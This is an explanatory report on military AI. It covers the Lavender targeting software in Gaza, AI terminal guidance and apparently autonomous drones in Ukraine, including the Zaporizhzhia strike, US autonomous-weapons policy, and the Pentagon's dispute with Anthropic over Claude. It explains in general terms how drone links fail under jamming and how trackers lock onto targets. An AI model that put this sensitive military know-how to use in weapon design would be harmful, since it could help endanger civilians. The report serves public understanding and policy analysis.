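Outside researchers have had no access to such records. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) found that it is difficult to identify the role of such software in a particular attack without privileged access.

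These limits affect the legal conclusions researchers can draw. Human Rights Watch says that Israeli forces would violate the law of war if they acted on the software's recommendations without sufficient scrutiny and harmed civilians. The German site Netzpolitik goes further in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, and reports that an analysis of Lavender shows the system violates that law.

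It is also unclear whether the military learned from the software's mistakes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model during operations. The Mediterranean policy institute IEMed (2025) lists a lack of assessments after strikes among the concerns observers have raised. If nobody establishes who died in a bombed house, developers can't learn whether the software identified the right person.

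### New testimony in 2026

The film *NAZA*, which premiered in Venice in September 2026, includes testimony from 24 Israeli military and intelligence insiders. Its title is a Hebrew abbreviation for collateral damage, and the interviewees use it to mean the number of civilians the army expected a strike to kill. According to News' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026), the film builds on investigations that +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published between 2023 and 2025. Abraham wrote many of these himself, so the film is not fully independent confirmation.

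The Times of Israel's *NAZA's claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for omitting verification and context. It also says that the film-makers did not ask the IDF to respond before release, and that the 24 witnesses do not corroborate one another because they speak about different subjects. Only one interviewee supports the most extreme figure, the 500 civilians the army expected to kill in an approved strike on a single target. The IDF denies planning, approving or carrying out any strike in Gaza with an expected toll close to that.

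The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems. Outsiders can't inspect those documents, so the claim about 500 civilians remains unproven. The evidence for limits of around 20 is stronger because some of it comes from sources other than the film.

### Decisions made before any strike

Before an officer spends 20 seconds on a name, other people have already made choices that constrain the decision, including the score at which Lavender flags a person. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold because superiors "really shouted" for more.

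Suppose that, in the invented population of 1,000,000 adults, lowering the threshold lets the software flag 95% of the fighters but also makes it wrongly flag 3% of everyone else. The list now contains 19,000 fighters and 29,400 others, so about 61% of the people on it are not fighters. The lower threshold has added 1,000 fighters and 19,600 other people. An accuracy check done at the old threshold no longer applies, even though the software is otherwise unchanged.

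Lavender's list also depended on who was counted as a militant in its training data. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. This would have trained the software to flag people who communicated like civil defence workers. The IDF's published rules allow attacks on members of an organised armed group and on people who directly participate in hostilities. Working in civil defence does not by itself meet either condition, so on this source's account, Lavender was trained on a broader category of people than the military's own rules allow it to attack.

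The limit on civilian deaths determines which flagged people the army may attack at home. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. Sources described approved tolls of more than 100 for senior commanders. By comparison, Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, said an expected toll of 15 required special permission from the head of Central Command, and the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero.

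*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* cites a separate investigation that drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023. The order let mid-ranking officers approve attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. Even by that account, a higher threshold let more strikes go ahead without a senior officer's review.

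A limit on deaths also depends on a correct estimate of how many people are in a building. B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in the houses. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake. The data seemed to come from systems for tracking evacuations and forecasting civilian harm, and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

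A limit on the number of civilians each strike is expected to kill does not limit the total. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and expects each to kill 10 civilians, it expects 10,000 civilian deaths, even though every strike is well below a limit of 20. An officer who approves one of these strikes does not have to consider the total.

### Whether the software increased the bombing

Ben Daniel argues that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, is more cautious. His experiment found no automation bias, and he worries more about software that correctly identifies lawful targets. The law of war permits attacks on such targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they could not find every target. Software that finds many more removes this restraint, so destruction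 can grow even if every strike is legal. Shereshevsky presents this as a theoretical argument and leaves open whether armies without such software would destroy much less.

The cabinet exchange from the start of the war supports both views. Halevi said he lacked approved targets, which suggests a faster supply of targets would have allowed more strikes. But Netanyahu reportedly replied that he did not care about targets and told Halevi to bring down buildings, so the government may have wanted heavy bombing with or without a target list.

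Abraham's sources also disagree about how long the army relied on Lavender for strikes on junior militants. One officer said the army bombed these men en masse for only a week or two, then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Others said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's results about two weeks into the war. If both accounts are right, much of that bombing took place before the approval. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, but no public evidence shows how many resulted from strikes that began with a Lavender score.

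## Why do some drones finish the attack without an operator?

The software used in Gaza ran before a strike, while officers were deciding whom and what to attack. In Ukraine, small attack drones increasingly use software in the last seconds of a strike, because that is when pilots are most likely to lose contact with them. Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from the drone's camera. Ukrainian forces used an average of more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

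### How the link fails

An FPV drone normally depends on two radio signals. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carries video back. Losing either usually ruins the attack, because the pilot can no longer steer the drone or can no longer see where it is going.

These signals travel in nearly straight lines, so hills, buildings and trees can block them. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes his six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian drone team. Jalopnik's *Why Cheap FPV Drones Aren't The Future Of Airpower* summarises his account and reports that a big tree in the way could cut the signal.

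The problem gets worse as the drone descends. Even over perfectly flat ground, the curve of the earth limits how far a radio signal can reach:

range in kilometres ≈ 4.1 × (√height of one antenna + √height of the other), with heights in metres

If the pilot's antenna stands two metres high, a drone flying at 100 metres can stay in contact up to about 47 kilometres away. When the drone drops to one metre, just before it hits a vehicle, the limit falls to about 10 kilometres. Crews typically work 10 to 15 kilometres behind their own front line, according to *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* (2026), so the link may fail at the end of the dive even on treeless ground. Taller masts and relay drones help but cannot restore the signal behind every building.

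Jamming has a similar effect. A jammer transmits radio noise on the frequencies the drone uses, and it succeeds when the noise at the receiver is stronger than the signal. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If a pilot is 10 kilometres from a truck that carries a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, a drone that has flown to within one kilometre of the truck receives the noise about 80 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. At 100 metres, the noise is almost 10,000 times as strong. Commands may therefore get through for most of the flight and fail near the target. To jam the video, the enemy has to overpower its signal at the pilot's antenna, which usually takes a transmitter on high ground or in the air.

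A drone that loses its link 300 metres from its target, flying at 20 metres a second, has to fly the last 15 seconds without its operator. An ordinary FPV drone usually veers off or crashes in that time, but one with terminal guidance can still hit the target.

### How terminal guidance takes over

While the link still works, the pilot marks a vehicle or dugout on the screen. Software on the drone stores what that part of the picture looks like. In each new video frame, it searches for the closest match, usually near the previous position, and steers the drone towards it. The software must keep updating the stored picture, because a truck looks ten times as wide from 30 metres as from 300. Some versions add a model trained on many images of vehicles, which helps the software tell the truck from the bush beside it.

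None of these steps needs a radio. Ukraine's TFL-1 module, for example, can continue the attack by itself if the link fails after a human has chosen the target, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The equipment is also cheap. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law mass-produces a module for $50 to $100. It also reports that the most widely used system, VGI-9, can follow targets moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

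According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), Ukraine began using AI terminal guidance on FPV drones on a large scale in 2025. In spring 2026 it added larger fixed-wing drones, which attack supply convoys up to about 240 kilometres behind the front. Ukrainian interceptor drones work in a similar way against Russia's long-range Shahed drones. According to the defence ministry's public description, reported by Outlook India, an operator selects the incoming drone and orders the attack, and the interceptor then completes it on its own. A mistake by an interceptor is less likely to kill anyone because its intended target has nobody aboard.

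Jamming can still defeat a drone that needs a person to choose the target. If jamming cuts the link five kilometres out, before the pilot has marked anything, the software has nothing to follow. Axe's claim that AI guidance has largely solved the jamming problem therefore goes too far for these drones. The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that drones with machine-learning functions still needed an operator to identify targets and generally needed some communication with that operator.

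### Hit rates with and without it

The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS's 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. According to The Decoder's summary, terminal guidance raised the hit rate of FPV drones from 10–20% to 70–80%, and crews often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims are consistent. A crew that wants a 90% chance of at least one hit needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15%, but only two at 75%.

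CSIS based these rates on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, not on a controlled comparison. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to overstate the rates, and crews may have kept the guided drones for easier targets or better weather. Breaking Defense (2025) gives a lower estimate, that guided drones were three or four times as likely to hit, but its article draws on Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, so the estimate may not be independent of CSIS's. Guided drones made up only about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases at the time, and results from a small early batch may not hold for hundreds of thousands.

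More recent figures are harder to compare. *Modeling the Lethality of Small Attack Drones and Loitering Munitions* reports that Ukrainian sources put the effectiveness of FPV drones at 20–50%, without separating guided drones from unguided ones. It also cites data from Ukrainian special operators that disabling a heavily protected armoured vehicle takes 10 to 15 drones, a success rate of only 7–10%. Disabling a vehicle is harder than hitting it, and terminal guidance does little to help drones get past the metal screens that Russian crews weld onto their vehicles.

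In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, the state-backed technology organisation, tested guidance modules from seven companies under the same conditions. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. The Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine reports that each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed.

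A module that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing such a test, so one pass is weak evidence about that module. The combined result for all seven modules is more informative. If each had a hit rate of 75%, about six would pass on average, which fits the CSIS figures. But nobody flew the same course without guidance, and the published conditions mention no jamming, smoke or decoys.

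The ministry also announced that AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* (2026). Because this figure counts strikes rather than the share that hit their targets, the increase may only mean that units flew more guided drones.

### From a chosen target to a type of target

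A tracker follows a truck that a pilot has marked, while recognition software can find a truck that nobody has marked by comparing the camera image with categories it learned in training. This makes an autonomous weapon possible, although the software may instead mark possible targets, as Maven does, and leave the choice to the pilot.

The same camera and computer can be used whether a pilot marks the target or software finds it, so outsiders may be unable to tell the difference by watching an attack. In announcing the September trial, the ministry said that each drone had to "detect and acquire" a vehicle, which could describe either method. On a test range with only one vehicle, both methods would look the same.

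Jamming gives armies a reason to use drones that recognise their own targets. Terminal guidance is useful only if the pilot can see the target before the link fails, and a jammer with a longer range can prevent that. A drone that recognises targets itself can still attack. CSIS found that the range of automatic recognition had grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions.

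CSIS also concluded in 2025 that such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets by themselves. Its later study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes an exception. It reports that Ukrainian specialists examined captured V2U drones and found a computer powerful enough for image recognition, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The drones also appeared to choose targets independently and to coordinate their flight using visual markings on one another.

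Ukraine is testing similar weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the *New York Times* that Ukrainian forces had tried out drones that select their own targets, using them against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said the tests had killed no civilians.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 was diving towards the petrol station when it hit the wall of a neighbouring building and exploded. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish account of the *New York Times* investigation, adds that the student tried to run as the drone approached her.

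The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model that Russia mass-produces. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why the Ukrainians who examined the wreckage believe that software, not an operator, picked the final target. The table compares their reasons with other possible explanations.

| Reported evidence | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator | Nobody was steering them | They could have followed a programmed route to a fixed point |
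| About six drones flew together and none transmitted a radio signal | No live video reached a pilot | A silent drone might still receive commands, though it would need an antenna |
| The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer | They could analyse images on board | The computer could have been there only for navigation |
| The computer held pictures of the terrain | The drone found its way by comparing them with the ground below | Who chose the final target |
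| The code listed the types of object the software had learned to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target by type | Whether it did so on 6 July, and whether outside experts would read the code in the same way |

The code is the most important evidence, because the rest would also be consistent with a drone that flew to preset coordinates. According to Rzeczpospolita, the Ukrainian specialists could read the code because the module was not encrypted, and they found that the module had been trained to recognise propane tanks, among other objects. Outside experts have not published an independent analysis.

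The evidence about the hardware is stronger. TechRadar pointed out in July that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip the recovered Molniya contained. Since then, *Times* reporters have photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones, and Nvidia has confirmed that the device in the photographs is its product. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article. Meduza says the two photographed drones were part of the same attack, whereas Rzeczpospolita says they came from earlier attacks.

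The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) both present the drone's autonomy as fact in their headlines. Bondar was more careful, telling the *Times* that if the findings hold, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI. Her degree of confidence seems right, because Ukraine's specialists have examined more Russian drones than anyone else but work for one side in the war.

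The drone seems to have been heading for the station and to have failed to get around the building in its way. It may have recognised the tanks correctly and killed three people because it could not reach the tanks. So even if the account is correct, it doesn't show that the software mistook people for a target.

People had also put civilians in danger by deciding to send armed drones to a petrol station in a city. Local officials told the *Times* that the Russian tests targeted fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. A pilot with the same orders might have attacked the same place, but a pilot with live video could also have seen the student running and turned away, which nobody could do with this drone.

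Ukraine says Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the Russians to study the failures and correct them. The Nvidia computer will be difficult to restrict because it costs a few hundred dollars and the company sells it to students and start-ups as a civilian product. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers there can get it through intermediaries.

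### After the operator's last input

The target may move somewhere more crowded after the last human decision, as it may while a missile is in flight. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers 225 metres in the 15 seconds after a drone loses its link at 300 metres, and a good tracker will follow it into a queue of traffic.

Bystanders also move, and someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers about 22 metres in 15 seconds, enough to come round a corner and reach a parked truck. Locking on from further away gives them more time. A drone that locks on at 500 metres flies for 25 seconds after the pilot's last necessary input. One that locks on at a kilometre flies for 50 seconds, and a pedestrian could walk 75 metres in that time.

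The pilot may also have seen very little when marking the target. On a camera with a 1,280-pixel-wide image and a 60-degree field of view, a five-metre car 500 metres away is about 11 pixels long, and a person is about one pixel wide. Crews often have a second drone overhead with a better camera, so they may know more than the attack drone's picture shows. But the second drone's operator could see a child run up to the target and still have no way to stop the attack.

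Trackers can also switch from one object to another. If a truck passes behind a tree or into smoke, the software has to find it again, and the closest match may be the next truck in the column or a civilian van. Because the software keeps updating its stored picture, it may then treat the van as the original target. There are no public data on how often this happens in combat, but the risk grows with the length of the flight. If a tracker had a 1% chance of losing its target each second, it would do so in 14% of 15-second flights and 39% of 50-second ones.

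These dangers have to be compared with those of the weapons an army would otherwise use, such as artillery shells, which also can't be recalled and have no cameras. Supporters of military AI argue, according to Rzeczpospolita, that an autonomous drone can still assess the scene just before impact. It can do this only if its makers have programmed it to detect more than the target, because a tracker that only follows a truck will not react to a child beside it.

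Accuracy is a better argument for terminal guidance. At a hit rate of 15%, a crew loses on average between five and six drones for every one that hits, compared with one for every three that hit at 75%. Each lost drone may explode somewhere unintended or lie in a field with a live warhead. In an area with many civilians, the more accurate drone could therefore do less harm overall, even though the pilot cannot stop it. The harm also depends greatly on what the drone does when the link fails, which its makers or users decide in advance.

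### Fibre-optic control

Armies can also keep the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with a cable. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a hair-thin glass thread as it flies, which carries both the video and the commands. Radio jamming does not affect the cable, and the drone can fly behind a hill or into a building without losing the video. The pilot sees the target clearly until impact and can steer away at the last moment.

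The thread can snag on branches or break, and the pilot then loses control, as when a radio link fails. The drone can't fly farther than the thread reaches, and a long spool weighs several kilograms that could otherwise go to explosives or batteries. Each drone also needs its own pilot throughout the flight.

Cost has also become a serious limit. The price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, while a complete radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to the Kyiv Independent. Both sides import most of their cable from China, often from the same suppliers. Russia has invested more heavily in these drones, so the price rise has hurt it more.

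At those prices, a $350 drone costs about $2,850 with a long spool and at most $450 with a terminal guidance module. Shorter spools cost less, and the figures leave out other differences between the drones. Still, an army that needs hundreds of thousands of drones a month has a strong financial reason to choose software over a cable, which means giving up the pilot's control in the last seconds.

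### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Uncrewed combat aircraft are jets, some nearly as large as a fighter, that steer themselves, keep formation and follow a route, but a person on the ground or in another aircraft gives them tasks and decides whether they may release a weapon. Two American prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. That December, in a test in Australia, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile after the crew of another aircraft authorised the shot.

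This arrangement works better under jamming because the aircraft doesn't need continuous contact to stay in the air. It needs contact when someone has to approve an attack, but a short coded approval gets through radio noise more easily than live video. If the approval never arrives, the aircraft can fly home with its weapons. An FPV drone can rarely do this because the drone is itself the weapon and its battery seldom lasts for the return flight.

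How well a person can judge an attack before approving it depends on the information they have. Over open sea, a radar track and an identification signal may be enough to identify an enemy aircraft. Before approving an attack on a vehicle in a village, the person would need recent pictures of the street, and sending those requires the kind of link that jamming disrupts. A fighter pilot who supervises several of these aircraft while flying another may also have little time to check the information.

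Uncrewed combat aircraft cost millions of dollars each, so they cannot replace the small drones that Ukraine uses in the hundreds of thousands. They also do not give anyone more control over a fire-and-forget missile after launch.

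## What must the human decide under law and policy?

No treaty requires a person to approve each attack before a weapon carries it out. The law of war sets out attackers' duties, but it doesn't list the tasks they may leave to a machine. Governments disagree about whether a new rule is needed. In 2026, the United States began revising its own policy.

### Three standards for human involvement

American policy requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many other governments, and the campaigners who want a treaty, prefer "meaningful human control". Another approach puts the human decision earlier, in the plan and orders that set what a weapon may attack, where and for how long.

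| Standard | What people must decide | What it would forbid | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate human judgment | How, when, where and why to use the weapon | A weapon that its users cannot understand or limit well enough for the mission | "Appropriate" has no fixed minimum |
| Meaningful human control | Enough about each use of force to direct or stop it | On most readings, a weapon that picks its own targets out of anyone's reach | Governments have not agreed what counts as meaningful |
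| Command through planning and orders | Types of target, area, duration and other limits | A weapon sent out without such limits, or used beyond them | The facts may change after the order |

Suppose a commander sends ten drones to a stretch of road behind the front, with orders to destroy any fuel truck they find there in the next two hours. The drones have no data link. If the commander has good reason to think that only military trucks use the road, the order itself satisfies the third standard. The American standard could also allow the attack, provided senior officials had approved the weapon. The standard of meaningful human control would probably rule out the attack, because nobody knows which trucks the drones will hit and nobody can call them back. All three standards would probably allow a ship's gun that fires by itself at incoming missiles while sailors supervise it.

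The United States deliberately left its standard vague. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, gives the example of a system that shoots down drones in a dangerous area, which may need less human input at the moment of firing than a loitering munition in a city.

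A flexible standard is reasonable, but outsiders can't easily show that a particular level of judgment was inappropriate. The Lieber Institute's analysis cites the 20-second checks reported from Gaza as a sign that such a standard can become a formality when software produces more targets than people can examine. It recommends minimum review procedures, systems that are easier to explain, and stricter control over high-risk functions.

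The Gaza example is also a problem for supporters of meaningful human control. An officer who spends 20 seconds reviewing a name can still reject it, so he has minimal control. To rule out such brief reviews, a treaty would have to specify how much time and information an officer needs.

American officials object that a rigid control requirement would force operators to steer weapons by hand and slow their response to fast-moving threats. This objection applies to the strictest versions of the standard. Requiring that someone be able to stop an attack is much less demanding than requiring that someone steer the weapon throughout.

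Command through planning resembles how armies already use artillery, whose crews often fire at a position they cannot see. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while a drone may search for hours. That is long enough for civilians to fill a road that was empty when the commander signed the order.

In practice, the American standard is close to this third approach. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which "can then operate autonomously". The United States also requires tests, training and, for some weapons, approval by senior officials.

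### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it has to stop or get further input from an operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

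American policy does not require a human in the loop. Contrary to news reports, it does not ban lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

The Lieber Institute's analysis describes a stricter rule, under which commanders and operators must be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary. The directive partly supports this reading, because it incorporates an ethical principle that the Pentagon should be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. But its definition of an autonomous weapon also includes weapons that nobody supervises after activation, and when such a weapon is out of contact, only its own software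 can stop it.

The directive's main safeguard is a senior review, which some weapons must pass twice.

| Weapon | Is a senior review required? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no mode intended to be autonomous | No |
| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends a staffed base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, by attacking objects such as missiles | No, if it is for local defence against urgent or massed attacks |
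| Supervised autonomous weapon that defends deployed uncrewed vehicles by attacking objects | No |
| Autonomous weapon that uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some electronic attacks, against objects | No |
| Other autonomous weapons, including any that select and attack people | Yes |
| Approved autonomous weapon whose software, mission, surroundings or targets have changed substantially | Yes, if the changes go beyond the earlier approval |

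The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence must approve the weapon before formal development. A similar group must approve it again before forces use it in operations. In the first review, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, keeps each attack within set limits and accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets. Before the second approval, developers must show that the controls and training work and that programmers can quickly correct unintended behaviour. Lawyers examine the weapon at both stages.

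Because the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by their intended use, a drone that could choose its own targets may still be exempt from the review. Commanders need approval to later use it as an autonomous weapon or modify it into one. That rule is useful only if someone notices the change, which in some cases might be just a new software setting.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for "urgent military need". The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver. The Pentagon must also report changes to the directive within 30 days and, until the end of 2029, submit an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

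It isn't publicly known whether any offensive autonomous weapon has passed the review. According to Just Security, the natural reading of the directive is that the United States doesn't currently authorise the deployment of such weapons, but the Pentagon has never said so directly. The Congressional Research Service says senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States is developing them. Policy permits these weapons after approval, so if the United States has none, that is a choice the Pentagon can reverse without new legislation.

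### The revisions of 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It also warns that relying on AI alone "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas", and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

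The doctrine describes how the military chooses targets and where it expects technology to lead. It doesn't exempt any weapon from Directive 3000.09. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, which a Pentagon spokesperson called a key update. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't compare it with the new one.

On 5 June President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to issue an update, with further reviews every year. The new text must fit a policy of faster AI adoption and fewer "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It doesn't specify which parts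 of the directive should change, or whether a person must approve each attack.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth to object. He warned that a hasty update could weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops or on civilians in allied countries (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He added that an enemy might manipulate a poorly tested weapon to cause such an incident, hoping that the host country would then expel American forces.

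The 90-day deadline was 3 September. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it, as it did with the doctrine.

Congress may write some of the directive into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the annual defence act, which it finished on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists the controls that the draft would require:

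- supervision by human operators, with enough data for them to monitor the system
- a way to intervene or end an attack
- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy

Read literally, the first three go further than the directive, because no operator can supervise or take control of a drone that searches for targets without a data link. How much further they go would depend heavily on the final wording.

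The draft would also make the senior review a legal requirement, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technologies. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

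The provision did not appear to have become law by early December. A committee draft takes effect only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it, or Congress overrides a veto. In October the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* noted that another section of the same draft, on a robotics command, appeared only in the Senate version. A Pentagon memo of 30 November still allowed that Congress might not pass legislation for that command.

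Hegseth had announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent (2026) obtained the November memo and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The memo sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin limited operations.

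Vincent reports that Congress must pass legislation to create the command. The National Law Review says that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress, but that the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need a new statute. The National Law Review's account is more specific and cites a precedent, Trump's re-establishment of US Space Command in 2019. The Senate would have to confirm the commander in either case.

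The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of affordable uncrewed weapons quickly. Under the Senate draft, a similar command would also have authority over operational testing, so the organisation under pressure to field drones would help judge whether they were ready. The senior review would be an outside check on autonomous weapons if the revised directive keeps it.

### How closely the Pentagon follows its own guidelines

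The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects in a report dated 14 October. Some of the 10 identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or support tactical decisions. The auditors asked one official from each project about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo.

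KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. But four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. A sample of 10 can't give a reliable rate for the whole department, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

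The office that teaches staff about the principles had authority to hire 10 people but had filled only three posts by February. The Pentagon agreed with the GAO's recommendation to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

In a January speech, Hegseth argued for accepting some of this risk, saying that for national security, the danger of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

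### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude was about limits that Anthropic wanted to add to those in law and policy. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. American forces reportedly used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

According to reporting cited by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials became concerned that the company might try to restrict that use. The Pentagon asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, but it refused to permit use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said autonomous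 weapons might be critical for national defence but current AI models were not reliable enough to power them.

A promise of lawful use would not have ruled out autonomous weapons, because American policy allows them after review. The Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, in such a weapon, so the two sides were arguing mostly about future uses and who should decide on them.

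The Pentagon was mainly concerned about depending on a supplier. It argued that lives could be lost if a model refused instructions during an operation. The presidential memorandum later turned this concern into general policy. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which the military depends, and it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, with temporary exceptions. On this view, elected leaders and the chain of command decide, within the law, how to use a military tool.

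Anthropic held that a developer who knows a model's weaknesses may decline to supply it for a task it can't perform safely. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon refers to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute.

On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, allowing up to six months for the transition. The government relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

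The courts reached different results mainly because the statutes define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that one refers to an "adversary" who might compromise a system, while the other covers "any person" who might manipulate it. On 27 August, a federal court in California struck down the designation under the first statute. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

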